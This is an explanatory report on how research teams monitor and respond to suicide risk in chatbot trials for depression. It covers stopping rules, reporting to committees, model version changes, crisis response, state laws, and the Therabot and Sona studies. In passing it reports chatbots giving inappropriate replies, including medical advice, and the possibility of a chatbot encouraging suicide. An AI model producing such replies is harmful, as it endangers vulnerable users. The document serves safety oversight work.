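The team should write its stopping rules before the first participant joins, when nobody yet has a result to protect. *A virtual-reality based intervention on thoughts of the future self* (Webb and van Gelder, 2025) describes a simple stopping rule for a trial in Freiburg that planned to recruit 60 people aged 18 to 24 with symptoms of depression, including some with suicidal thoughts. After two serious adverse events "in a row", the researchers would pause the trial and consider whether to continue.

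The rule names a number, which is good, but "in a row" could mean two consecutive participants or any two events without a review in between. The rule also counts serious events whatever their cause, so two unrelated road accidents would pause the trial. That is reasonable in a study of 60 people, because a pause lasts a few days.

The right number depends on how many serious events would happen anyway. The table gives the chance that a rule would at some point pause the imagined trial, with 100 people in its generative arm.

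| True rate of serious events over four weeks | Pause after two events | Pause after three events |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 8% |
| 2% | 60% | 32% |
| 5% | 96% | 88% |

If 1% is the normal rate for depressed adults, the two-event rule has about a one in four chance of interrupting a harmless trial. The three-event rule interrupts fewer harmless trials, but if the chatbot doubled the risk, the trial would still run to the end about two times in three. The two-event rule is the better choice here because a pause causes little disruption and can be reversed. Ending the trial permanently should require more evidence, including a comparison with the scripted arm.

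Some single events should be enough for a pause:

- The chatbot encourages suicide or explains a method.
- An alert about a participant in danger reaches nobody.
- A participant is seriously harmed, and the transcript suggests that a reply contributed.

Every participant in the arm is talking to the same model, so another participant could get a similar reply the same night. The team can quickly investigate by feeding the same conversation to the model 100 times and counting how often it goes wrong. If it goes wrong 40 times, there is a fault to fix before anyone uses the chatbot again. If it never does, the reply may have been a rare accident, although by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

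The team could pause the trial by stopping enrollment, replacing the generated replies with fixed text, or switching the chatbot off. The protocol should state what would trigger each kind of pause. It should also name who contacts current users, since a depressed person who opens the app at night and finds that it no longer works may take that as another rejection.

### What the committee has to hear, and how soon

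Safety boards advise, but the ethics committee can withdraw its approval, so it needs to know about serious problems too. The Common Rule requires institutions to have written procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others", but it does not define "promptly". The FDA's device rules give an investigator at most ten working days to report an unanticipated adverse effect of the device. Webb and van Gelder promised to tell their committee within 15 days about any serious event that was unexpected and possibly related to the intervention.

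For a four-week chatbot trial, these limits are long. If a participant attempts suicide on day 3 after a disturbing conversation and the committee hears on day 18, everyone who joined at the same time is already past the halfway point. The committee can set a shorter limit as a condition of approval, such as 24 hours for a death, a suicide attempt or a failed alert, and a week for other serious events. It should also ask for reports of dangerous replies that hurt nobody. Federal guidance treats a problem as reportable if it is unexpected, possibly related to the research and suggests a greater risk than was previously known. A chatbot explaining a suicide method to a participant who is writing a novel meets all three conditions.

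### When the model changes during the trial

This monitoring assumes the chatbot on day 20 is the one the committee approved. The MRCT Center distinguishes locked systems, which stay fixed, from adaptive ones, which keep learning from new data. For an adaptive system, it wants the team to limit how far the system may change, measure its performance over time and decide in advance what would send the study back to the committee. If performance falls, the team can return to an earlier version that worked.

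Chatbots can change during a trial, even though most do not retrain themselves. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations will respond differently to the same participant in week four, even if the underlying model is identical. The team may also edit the chatbot's standing instructions or the documents it draws on. The supplier can replace the model, and if the team's software requests a commercial model only by its general name, it may get whatever version is current. A vendor can also add a feature nobody requested, as happened with Tessa.

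There are two good ways to keep the model fixed. Abroms and colleagues used the version of GPT-4o dated 20 November 2024 and named it in their paper. Clare's developer ran its own copy of Llama, an open-weight model, so no outside supplier could alter it. Clare did receive minor software updates during the study. Schäfer and colleagues say that these did not affect the model, the therapeutic content or the safeguards, but that further details are proprietary. They may well be right, but outsiders can't check. A committee should be able to see a dated list of every change, in confidence if necessary.

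A team that relies on a dated model version should ask when the supplier plans to withdraw it, and finish the trial before then. It should also run its saved test conversations every night to catch unannounced changes. With 300 tests and a normal failure rate of 1%, about three will fail on a typical night. Fifteen failures would be a clear warning, but six could easily be chance, so the tests will detect a large change at once but a small one only after several nights.

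The German team will seek its committee's approval before any significant amendment, much as American rules require. Webb and van Gelder promised only to report changes to the intervention "promptly", which could mean after participants had received them. For a chatbot, it would help to agree in the protocol which changes need approval first and which need only be reported.

| Change | What the team should do |
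|---|---|
| A corrected typing error on a button, or a faster server | Record it and mention it in the next report |
| A new version of the language model | Repeat the safety tests and get approval before switching |
| New clinical documents, a memory feature or looser filters | Get approval before switching |
| A different classifier, or a higher threshold for alerts | Test it on saved conversations and get approval before switching |
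| A filter that blocks a dangerous reply staff have just found | Add it at once to remove the immediate hazard, then tell the committee |
| A change by the supplier that the team discovers afterwards | Pause enrolment, repeat the tests and tell the committee the same day |

Teams are most likely to overlook the classifier because participants never see it. But if a new version misses twice as many disclosures, the trial becomes more dangerous even though the chatbot's replies look the same.

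After a change is approved, the team can let current participants finish with the old version, if it is still available and safe, and give the new one only to people who join later. Each participant then gets a single treatment, and the team can analyse the two groups separately. If the team has to withdraw the old version, staff should tell participants before the switch, because someone who has confided in the chatbot for two weeks may notice that it suddenly sounds unfamiliar.

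## What must researchers do when a participant tells the chatbot about a crisis?

An alert helps a participant only if somebody acts on it. Who must act, and how much they must do, depends on several duties that people often confuse. The best-known legal duty does not apply to the many chatbot researchers who are computer scientists or psychologists without a clinical licence.

### Whom each duty binds

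In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff two months after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. Campus police had briefly detained him, but nobody had warned her. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. Many other states adopted some version of the rule, though some of them allow therapists to give a warning without requiring it.

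Tarasoff is a poor guide to most crises in a chatbot trial, because it concerns danger to other people. Two years after that ruling, a California appeals court refused to extend the duty to warn to cases of suicide. Clinicians must still treat suicidal patients with reasonable care, but that duty comes from ordinary malpractice law and depends on a professional relationship. A psychiatrist who reads a participant's transcript and calls to assess her may well create such a relationship, while a doctoral student in computer science who only reads the transcript probably does not.

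| Source of the duty | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Approved protocol and consent form | Everyone working on the study | Whatever the team promised, such as a call within an hour |
| Safety monitoring under the Common Rule | Teams whose studies need full or expedited approval | Monitoring where appropriate, with no set response |
| Duty to protect | Therapists, in respect of their patients | Reasonable care for a person whom the patient threatens |
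| Child abuse reporting laws | Listed professions in most states, everyone in some, such as Texas | A report to the authorities |
| Moral duty to rescue | Anyone who can prevent grave harm at little cost | Help within their reach |
| Ancillary care | Researchers, towards their own participants | Some care beyond what the study needs |

For researchers who are not clinicians, the duty to respond comes mainly from the study protocol. If the protocol requires a call within an hour, a programmer who ignores an alert has broken the terms of the committee's approval. But the research team writes the protocol, and if it is vague, it's unclear what anyone on the team must do.

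Confidentiality rules can limit how researchers respond to a crisis. NIH-funded research automatically gets a Certificate of Confidentiality, which bars researchers from disclosing identifiable information unless a law requires it, the participant has consented or another narrow exception applies. A researcher with no legal duty to report a suicidal message may therefore need the participant's prior consent to call a relative or the police.

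American law generally doesn't require a stranger to rescue someone who is drowning, although Germany makes it a crime to withhold reasonable help in an emergency. Morally, a researcher who happens to see a message about a suicide plan has to do something, because a phone call takes so little effort. But this duty to respond doesn't explain why the team should have arranged for someone to read the messages.

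Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky argued in 2004 that participants partly entrust their health to researchers when they permit procedures that would otherwise intrude on them. On their view, researchers then owe some care for problems those procedures may uncover, and they owe more if the participant is vulnerable or the relationship is long. Someone who lets a team store a month of her most private conversations has given an unusually broad permission.

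### What a panel of experts agreed

*Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) offers the most detailed guidance, though it predates today's chatbots. Its panel of scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts considered studies that track people at risk of suicide through phones and wearable sensors. The panel counted 70% support as agreement.

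Nineteen of the 21 experts who answered the final survey would not exclude anyone solely because they were at high risk. All 21 wanted the consent process to warn participants not to rely on the study to keep them alive. The panel wanted researchers to collect each participant's telephone number, email and home address, along with contact details for at least one other person who could help reach them. It agreed that staff should check the data at least every weekday and respond to "imminent risk" within 12 hours. Most members thought an automated message was enough for participants at low or moderate risk, but 94% wanted someone from the team to contact those at high risk directly.

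The two time limits work poorly together. The statement's summary starts the 12 hours when the team learns of the risk, so a team that checks only on weekdays could answer a Friday evening message on Monday evening and still comply. Elsewhere, the statement counts from when the warning arrives, which makes more sense for the person in danger. Some 58% of panel members wanted more than the agreed minimum, choosing checks at least daily, including weekends, but this fell short of the 70% threshold.

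Actual practice was even less strict. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 59 such studies, only 58% of which reported monitoring answers and intervening while the study ran.

The panel was judging studies that mainly observe people. In a chatbot trial, the team's own software answers a disclosure within seconds, so the team is responsible for a response even when no staff are working.

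### Does reading a message create the duty?

Some researchers worry that reading transcripts during a study makes them responsible for responding to a crisis. They reason that if nobody opens the transcripts until the study ends, nobody will know about a crisis or be blamed for ignoring it. This worry has some basis, because staff can't call a participant about a message they haven't seen, and participants may come to depend on a team that promises to monitor their messages. American courts can hold someone liable for starting to help and then doing it carelessly, so a university's lawyer has a reason to recommend promising little.

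Researchers' duty to respond to a crisis should not depend only on whether they have read what the participant wrote. If it did, a team could reduce its obligations by delaying the transcripts by a month, switching off the alerts or deleting participants' telephone numbers, all of which would put participants in more danger.

The duty more plausibly begins when the team can foresee disclosures. Researchers who recruit 200 depressed people and give them a program that invites them to confide should expect some to mention suicide, so they have to arrange a response before the first person joins. Reading a message then determines what a particular staff member must do next. The Tarasoff court reasoned similarly when it applied a therapist's duty to dangers the therapist should have recognised.

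Some studies have reasonable grounds for not monitoring participants live, so the lack of live monitoring should not condemn a study by itself. *SIMON*, a four-week study of suicidal thoughts, does not respond to risk in real time, partly because experts disagree on how to identify acute risk and partly because staff could not monitor the data continuously. Instead, it shows participants helpline details several times. *Study Protocol for an Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* does not ask for names, so its researchers could not phone anyone. Nock's panel accepted automated messages as sufficient in anonymous studies.

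Those studies ask people questions but otherwise change little in their lives. A chatbot trial gives participants a companion that may answer badly, or keep them from telling a friend who would have answered well. Anonymity is therefore much harder to defend in the imagined trial. An honest notice that nobody reads the chats may be enough for a chatbot that helps healthy students revise. For depressed participants, the team should arrange monitoring, especially since a good classifier would produce fewer than two alerts a day.

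Researchers can meet their duty to respond without contacting participants after every disclosure. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that calling participants each time they report self-harm could defeat the purpose of a self-harm study and discourage them from reporting it. Contacting participants who score high for suicidal intent would not compromise the study in the same way.

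### A helpline number

The usual automatic response to a suicidal message is a helpline number, normally 988 in the United States. It appears instantly, at any hour, and costs the team almost nothing. Researchers know very little about whether people then call it.

Coppersmith and colleagues studied 74 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. For two weeks, participants answered questions on their phones. If they rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, a scripted tool called ResourceBot offered crisis services and tried to overcome their objections to using them. ResourceBot appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. In 165 follow-up surveys, sent an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service. The most common reasons were that participants didn't think it would help or had handled the problem alone. Because at most 35 people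 answered those surveys, the true share who would use a service could still be around 8%, but that would hardly justify relying on ResourceBot.

People were more willing to click in a Dutch trial. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,222 visitors to the national helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little wish to make contact. One group read a message tailored to their reason for hesitating, and the other general advice. About a third of the 772 who finished followed a link to the helpline, and tailoring didn't help (33.1% with the tailored message, 35.7% with general advice). However, these people had already sought out a suicide helpline's website, and the researchers could not trace later calls because the service is anonymous.

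An earlier trial on Koko found that a tool like ResourceBot raised reported use of crisis services by 23%. In *Chatbot Safety*, Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, cautions that nobody verified the calls. He sees little evidence that displaying a phone number is effective.

The helplines themselves may still save lives. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) describes a study that found 11% fewer suicides among people aged 15 to 34 after 988 launched than projected from earlier trends. The difference was greater in the ten states with the most use of the line. Other changes may have contributed, and the result doesn't show how many chatbot users who see the number will dial it.

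Fear is one reason people don't use the 988 crisis line. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, from Syracuse University's Maxwell School, describes a survey in which 87.1% of respondents had at least one concern about 988. Common concerns included police involvement and forced hospitalisation. People with suicidal thoughts were much less willing to use the line. WHYY's *Social media posts voice concerns over 988 hotline* reports that the line's policy is to call emergency services only when a caller can't or won't agree on a safety plan and seems likely to harm themselves imminently. A chatbot could include this policy in its message, though the Dutch result suggests that doing so may have only a modest effect.

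### A call, a visit or the police

A clinician can ask by telephone about intent, plans and access to means, then help the participant write a safety plan that lists warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. The best evidence for calls comes from a study of 1,376 patients in American emergency departments, published in 2017. About 18% of those who got extra screening, written resources and a year of follow-up calls attempted suicide during that year, compared with 23% of those who got usual care. One unexpected call from a research team may do less than repeated calls that are part of a patient's care.

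Many participants will not answer the phone, as the Sona team found, and others may be less candid if they expect a call. Coppersmith and colleagues report that research on this effect has had mixed results.

A team with few clinicians can train other people to make first contact. In the study reported in *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, trained master's students contacted participants within 15 minutes of a warning, then called the participants' parents if they got no answer within another 15 minutes.

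An emergency contact may be able to check on the participant in person. There is little evidence on whether calling one prevents harm, and the call may cause harm. The contact could be a husband the participant fears, or a mother who doesn't know her daughter is gay. At enrolment, staff should ask participants whom they must not call. In a crisis, staff can tell the contact that they are worried about the participant's safety without revealing what she wrote.

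Nock's panel split evenly on whether to ask the police for a welfare check. Officers can enter a locked flat, but some experts called police checks the last possible option and pointed out that force and death are more common when police have contact with racial minorities. In the ResourceBot study, 17 of the 74 participants gave "no police" as a reason for avoiding crisis lines. A visit can end in handcuffs or an unwanted hospital stay, and if the alert was false, the researchers have put someone who was safe through that. There is no good estimate of how often these visits prevent a suicide.

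Kleiman, one of the organisers of the panel, advises researchers to decide in advance whether, when and how they would call emergency services, and to call them only as a last resort. Some American counties can send a mobile crisis team with a mental health worker instead. Staff should find out which counties can do this before anyone enrols, because they will not have time to check during a crisis at night.

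Software can show the helpline number to everyone who triggers an alert, because this does little harm. A person should decide on every later step, because half or more of the alerts may be false.

### What the law requires of consumer chatbots

Companies that sell chatbots mostly have to do no more than refer users in crisis to a service. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company that runs a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must publish details of the protocol, and people injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027 it must also report each year how many referrals it issued. It doesn't have to find out whether users contacted the service, or have a person read the conversation.

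According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026, though most take effect in 2027. All require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for people who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's procedure must draw on clinical best practice, but the AI can provide the further intervention.

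California added stronger rules for children in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must, from July 2027, either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would endanger the child, or give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line. If the company knows that the child has seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) described a stricter rule, under which companies would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm.

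There was still no federal statute on 25 October 2026, according to Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*.

These laws can apply to trials. SB 243 covers anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for "internal research", but that phrase appears in a list of business uses and poorly describes a trial with outside participants. The law would probably cover the generative chatbot in the imagined trial but might not cover the scripted one. Even so, it would make sense to meet the crisis rules in both arms.

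Adam's Law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only in educational settings, but a depression trial does not fit that exemption. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to treat a child's mental health, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device and federal health privacy law applies. A team planning a trial with Californian teenagers after July 2027 will need legal advice on whether an investigational device qualifies for this exception.

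State restrictions on AI therapy may stop a trial. Moen reports that Illinois prohibits offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Vermont's law, enacted in June 2026, makes an exception tied to approval by an institutional review board, according to Digital Health Insights. Bills from the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly also define ethics-approved research. A committee reviewing an online trial therefore has to ask where participants live, because the same board's approval may have more legal effect in one state than in another.

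### Two o'clock on a Sunday morning

Suppose a woman in the generative arm of the imagined trial writes at 2 a.m. on Sunday that she has chosen how to kill herself and will do it that evening, after her sister goes home. The team works from nine to five, Monday to Friday, so it would not be back at work until Monday morning.

If nobody reads the alert until the first person reaches their desk, it will go unread for 31 hours. The panel's 12 hours, counted from the message, would end at 2 p.m. on Sunday, still before the time she named.

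The protocol should have settled several things before she enrolled.

1. What she sees first. The software should hold back the model's reply and show fixed text, the same in both arms. It should ask whether she is safe now, offer a button that calls or texts 988, and tell her that nobody on the team has read her message yet. The chat should stay open, with fixed replies, so that she doesn't lose her only company at that moment.

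2. Who gets woken. The alert should ring a named clinician, and then a second one if the first doesn't respond within ten minutes. A team that can't run a rota could pay a crisis service to cover nights and weekends. In *Characterizing proximal risk for depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation*, researchers plan to have clinicians available whenever participants receive surveys, but chatbot users choose their own hours. Closing the chatbot overnight would make staffing easier, though she might simply open ChatGPT. If the team can arrange no cover at all, the committee should not approve the trial.

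3. Whom the clinician calls, and in what order. The clinician should read the conversation and ring her at once, then text and try again. If she doesn't answer, the clinician can ring her sister, provided she has named her as a contact. Her message suggests that there are some hours left and that someone is with her, so sending the police at half past two would be hard to justify. That changes if her next message says she has started, or if the sister has already left and nobody can reach her.

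4. Where she is. Staff need her home address and should ask whether she is there tonight. Dialling 911 normally connects a caller to dispatchers near the caller, so a clinician in Boston trying to help someone in Ohio needs the direct number of her local dispatch centre.

5. Who may break confidentiality. The clinician on call should have the authority to contact her sister or the emergency services without waiting for the lead researcher to wake up. The consent form must already permit it.

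6. When the team's part ends. Somebody should ring again on Sunday afternoon, before the time she named, and on Monday. With her permission, they can hand over to her own doctor or therapist. The team also has to record the event, tell the committee and decide with her whether she keeps using the chatbot. Nock's panel opposed removing people for being at high risk, but it was not considering a study whose own software might have made them worse.

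The on-call clinician may not be the first to see the message. Suppose a doctoral student logs in on a Sunday morning to fix a bug and finds it, with no sign that anyone has responded. She is off duty and has no clinical training, but she now knows that a participant plans to die that evening. Everyone with access to the transcripts should have the on-call number, and the protocol should require them to call it in such a case.

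## What happened when participants disclosed a crisis?

Few research teams have published what happened after a participant disclosed a crisis. The most detailed accounts for generative chatbots come from the Therabot and Sona studies. Therabot's staff read every message, while Sona's clinicians contacted people whom a questionnaire or a classifier had flagged. Two trials of more conventional programs relied on services that participants' universities or employers already ran. Usually, no one reads what people confide to consumer chatbots.

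### Therabot, where staff read every message

The Therabot team at Dartmouth used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The team excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, then randomly assigned 106 participants to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

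Although the team had screened participants, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, according to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. Users sent about 26,000 messages in total, an average of 260 each, so staff intervened roughly once every 900 messages. The 15 safety concerns involved at most 14% of participants, and possibly fewer, because the summary counts interventions rather than people.

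In *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who leads Therabot's development, told Hepburn that the team monitored every message to and from the chatbot in near real time, whether or not the software had flagged it. When a risk classifier flagged something, it also paged the team, and the participant saw a flashing button that offered 911, 988 and a crisis text line (Hepburn, *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*). A member of the care team then called or texted to assess the person and connect them with more help if needed. Some of these alarms were false, because people can mention death without intending to act.

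This supervision did not stop bad replies from reaching participants, since staff contacted people to correct those 13 replies only after the chatbot had sent them. By contrast, Vermont's new law requires a licensed professional to review AI-generated mental health advice before a patient sees it, according to Valley News (2026).

Therabot also continued the conversation during a crisis and generated its own replies. Jacobson preferred this to ending the conversation because a person who refuses to ring a helpline would still have "something they're already willing to engage with". The ResourceBot study gives his view some support, since none of its follow-up surveys recorded anyone using a crisis service. But the Therabot trial can't show whether the generated crisis replies helped, because staff were contacting the same people. Letting the model continue is defensible when someone is reading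 along and can step in, but the fixed replies suggested for the imagined trial are safer if nobody is.

Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating disorder concerns by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These figures compare users with their own starting point, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. The waiting list group improved less, and the difference was statistically significant at four and eight weeks. Therabot users also had a team that read their messages and contacted them when something looked wrong, so the trial tested a chatbot with close human supervision. The same chatbot might do worse without it. The comparison also cannot show whether Therabot made crises more or less common, because the people on the waiting list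 had no conversations for staff to read.

By July 2026, several further trials of Therabot were finishing or about to start, but Dartmouth had reported no results from them. One is a four-week study for people with cannabis use disorder, anxiety and depression. Find Trial's *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression* lists 15 planned participants and no control group. Even if none of the 15 had a serious crisis, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

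Jacobson expects later trials to rely more on classifiers and less on people reading everything. The model will also change, since the 2025 results came from versions built on Falcon and Llama 2, open models that are now old. The first trial's safety record may therefore not carry over to a new Therabot study.

Michael Heinz, a Dartmouth psychiatrist and the trial paper's first author, told Valley News that he thought some participants were disappointed when the trial ended. His team now ends each study with a formal hand-off. Therabot remains available only in approved research, so participants can't download it afterwards.

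### Following one alert in the Sona study

Glasner and colleagues recruited American adults through the research recruitment websites Prolific and CloudResearch. Sona's clinicians did not read every conversation. In the first phase, only a participant's answer to PHQ-9 item 9 could trigger an alert. In the second, something a participant told the chatbot could also trigger one.

Suppose a participant fills in the questionnaire at ten o'clock on a Tuesday morning and scores 1 on item 9.

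1. A message appears at once in the app. It tells the participant that someone from the team will be in touch and gives crisis numbers that they can call or text in the meantime.

2. The system posts an alert in the clinical team's Slack channel. The first clinician to take the case marks it with an "eyes" emoji so that colleagues know someone is dealing with it.

3. The clinician telephones, typically within about five minutes in the first phase. If nobody answers, the clinician emails a list of crisis and mental health services and tries up to three more times over the next three days. In the second phase, clinicians could also text.

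4. If the participant answers, the clinician goes through the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, or ASQ. Its four main questions cover recent suicidal thoughts and any past attempts. Anyone who answers yes to at least one hears a fifth question, about whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves right now.

5. A yes to any of the first four questions leads to a fuller assessment and, where appropriate, a safety plan.

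6. A yes to the fifth makes the case acute. The clinician tries to keep the participant on the line while a colleague contacts the people named as emergency contacts. If the participant needs to be seen in person, the clinician helps arrange transport to an emergency department. If nobody can confirm that the participant is safe, the clinician asks local services for a welfare check.

The system kept reminding clinicians about each alert until they recorded the outcome. This guards against a common failure in group chats, where everyone assumes someone else has replied.

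After each conversation ended, a classifier using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 read the whole transcript to decide whether to raise an alert. It could also see summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but it could raise an alert only if the latest conversation contained evidence of danger. This rule prevents repeated alerts about an old disclosure, but the classifier could miss someone who gives only a small hint each evening for two weeks, which is how some harms that build up over weeks would appear.

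### What the 11-minute average leaves out

On average, clinicians first tried to contact participants 11.2 minutes after an alert in the first phase and 11.5 minutes in the second, far less than the 12 hours that Nock's panel allowed. But the second average covers only 91 of the 284 alerts, because the team could not calculate a response time for the rest. That is odd, because Glasner and colleagues also report that clinicians fully documented every alert.

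The longest recorded wait was 58 minutes. However, 11 alerts, eight of them from conversations, arrived at the weekend, when no clinicians were scheduled to work. An alert on Saturday evening would have waited more than a day for the next shift, so either somebody responded while off duty or the average leaves out the longest waits. A committee that reads "11 minutes" in a protocol should also ask for the slowest responses and the number of alerts with no recorded time.

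For conversations, the clock also started too late, because the classifier checked a chat only after it ended. If someone mentioned suicide at the beginning of a 40-minute chat, the classifier would not have processed the message until 40 minutes later. Sona might have responded well during that time, but no clinician would have known.

### Most people did not answer

However quickly clinicians called, they reached only 31% of the people with alerts in the first phase and 42% in the second.

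| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the first questionnaire | 624 | 650 |
| People with at least one alert | 81 | 172 |
| People whom a clinician reached | 25 | 73 |
| People who completed the ASQ | 22 | 53 |
| People in an acute crisis | 0 | 1 |
| People who made a safety plan | Not reported | 15 |

The table's first row excludes people who did not finish the questionnaire, because it could not flag them. In the first phase, this was 160 of the 784 people who consented and downloaded the app. In the second phase, it was 22 people.

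Text messages probably explain part of the improvement in the second phase. Of its 98 successful contacts, 58 were by telephone and 28 by text. But the second phase also had longer staff hours, and clinicians had more chances to reach people with several alerts. The definition of success also expanded to include a reply to an email or text. Counting the two people in the first phase who had acknowledged an email would raise that phase's figure from 31% to 33%.

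Many of the people who did answer were not in immediate danger. In the first phase, 15 of the 22 who completed the ASQ answered no to all four main questions. In the second, 30 of 71 completed assessments had the same result. A cut-off of 1 on item 9 picks up passing thoughts, so it produces many calls. Glasner and colleagues suggest that participants could complete the ASQ on their phones when they join, so that clinicians could call the most urgent cases first. This would save staff time but depend on people in the greatest danger disclosing it on a form.

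The 155 people whom clinicians never reached are a bigger worry. Most of them talked to Sona again (48 of 56 in the first phase and 55 of 99 in the second), and together they had 990 more conversations with it.

Some participants were probably avoiding the clinician's call, as Glasner and colleagues acknowledge. Sona could still have shown them a fixed note when they were willing to type, saying that a clinician had tried to call and offering buttons to choose a time or answer by text. Locking people out until they picked up would be a bad idea, since it would punish them for disclosing and might send them to a chatbot with no clinicians involved.

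Nobody knows how many of the 155 people who never answered were in serious danger. Across both phases, one of the 75 people who completed the ASQ was in an acute crisis. At the same rate, about two of the 155 would have been. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 7.2%, which would mean 11. Even that may be too low, because people who ignore a clinician's calls may differ from those who take them, and the one person in an acute crisis had ignored the calls for a month.

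### The acute case

This participant had scored above zero on item 9 at the start of the second phase. Clinicians phoned, emailed and texted several times without success.

About 30 days later, the participant completed the follow-up questionnaire and triggered another alert. They again did not answer the telephone, but they did reply to texts and told the clinician that they were having suicidal thoughts and had made concrete plans. They declined the fuller assessment and a safety plan.

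The clinician sent crisis resources and tried to contact the participant's emergency contact, but could not reach them. The clinician judged that the danger might be imminent and then asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check. The service worked with local police, who found the participant and spoke to them in person. The participant denied any suicidal intent, received information about local services and did not go to hospital. The county service later followed up.

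The clinician's decision looks reasonable. The participant had described a plan and refused help, and their emergency contact was unavailable, so a visit was one of the few options left. The visit's effect is less clear. The participant may have felt safer by the time the police arrived, or may have denied everything because the police were there.

The month before the visit is more troubling. Clinicians had followed the protocol, which allowed three further calls over three days, and then had no scheduled reason to try again until the second questionnaire. Glasner and colleagues do not report whether the participant used Sona during that month, or when the plans began. A weekly questionnaire, like the one in the German trial, would have given the team three more chances to notice. A rule that kept unanswered alerts open until someone had heard from the participant would also have given the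 team more chances.

It also matters that the questionnaire raised both alerts. A team that watched only conversations might never have found this person.

The study can't show whether contact with clinicians made people safer. Of the 133 people who reported suicidal thoughts at the start of the second phase, 83 completed the questionnaire again a month later, and 45 of those scored zero. But the other 50 did not answer, the study had no control group, and suicidal thoughts often subside without treatment. Glasner and colleagues also do not compare the later scores of the people clinicians reached with those of the people they missed.

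### What the classifier test could not measure

The Sona team tested its classifier on conversations from outside the study, which four clinical experts had labelled. The classifier flagged all 58 conversations that contained current, active suicidal thoughts, and wrongly flagged two of the 309 that contained no sign of a crisis. These excellent results match those of the first classifier in the earlier example of 10,000 conversations. But because the test included only 58 crises, the true share it catches could be as low as about 94%.

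The test left out the hardest cases. Its harmless group excluded any conversation with a warning sign, so the 99.4% figure doesn't show how often the classifier raises an unnecessary alert about ambiguous remarks. Because the crisis group included only active suicidal thoughts, the test also can't show how the classifier handles someone who hints that their family would be happier without them.

Clinicians also searched participants' real conversations for missed disclosures and found none, but they read only the conversations of people who had already reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire or triggered an alert. They would not have read the conversations of someone who scored zero and then confided in Sona without setting off the classifier. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many disclosures the classifier missed. Reading a random sample of the other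 participants' conversations would have helped them estimate this.

These two studies give other teams a rough idea of the workload. Sona's classifier raised 50 alerts among 650 people in a month, or about 8 per 100. Therabot's staff intervened over safety 14 times per 100 users. The teams used different thresholds and recruited different people, so the rates are not directly comparable. But a team that gives a generative chatbot to 100 people with depression should plan for roughly 8 to 14 alerts or interventions, plus a larger number from questionnaires.

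### Two trials that handed cases to existing services

*Cerina* (Eylem-van Bergeijk, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) tested an anxiety app on students at Ulster University in Northern Ireland. The app offered a fixed course of seven cognitive behavioural therapy sessions, with a chatbot that started conversations about the exercises. The researchers randomised 158 students to the app or a six-week wait.

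The team excluded 26 other students because they reported suicidal thoughts on the first questionnaire. It passed their details to the university's Student Well-being service, which rang each of them to arrange a conversation with an adviser. Seven did not respond, ten did not need support, seven began using the service, and two already had help elsewhere.

The service therefore got an answer from 19 of 26 students (73%), far more than Sona's clinicians did. The groups differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single cause. One plausible reason is that students already knew the service that called them and had just asked for help with anxiety at the same university. Sona's participants had signed up through a research website and then got a call from a stranger. A chatbot team could ask a participant's own clinic to make the first call, provided the participant agrees at enrolment.

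The Ulster team also stored students' names separately from the research records, but gave the well-being service access to the key that connected them. The service's staff could therefore find a student in danger even though the researchers worked with coded data.

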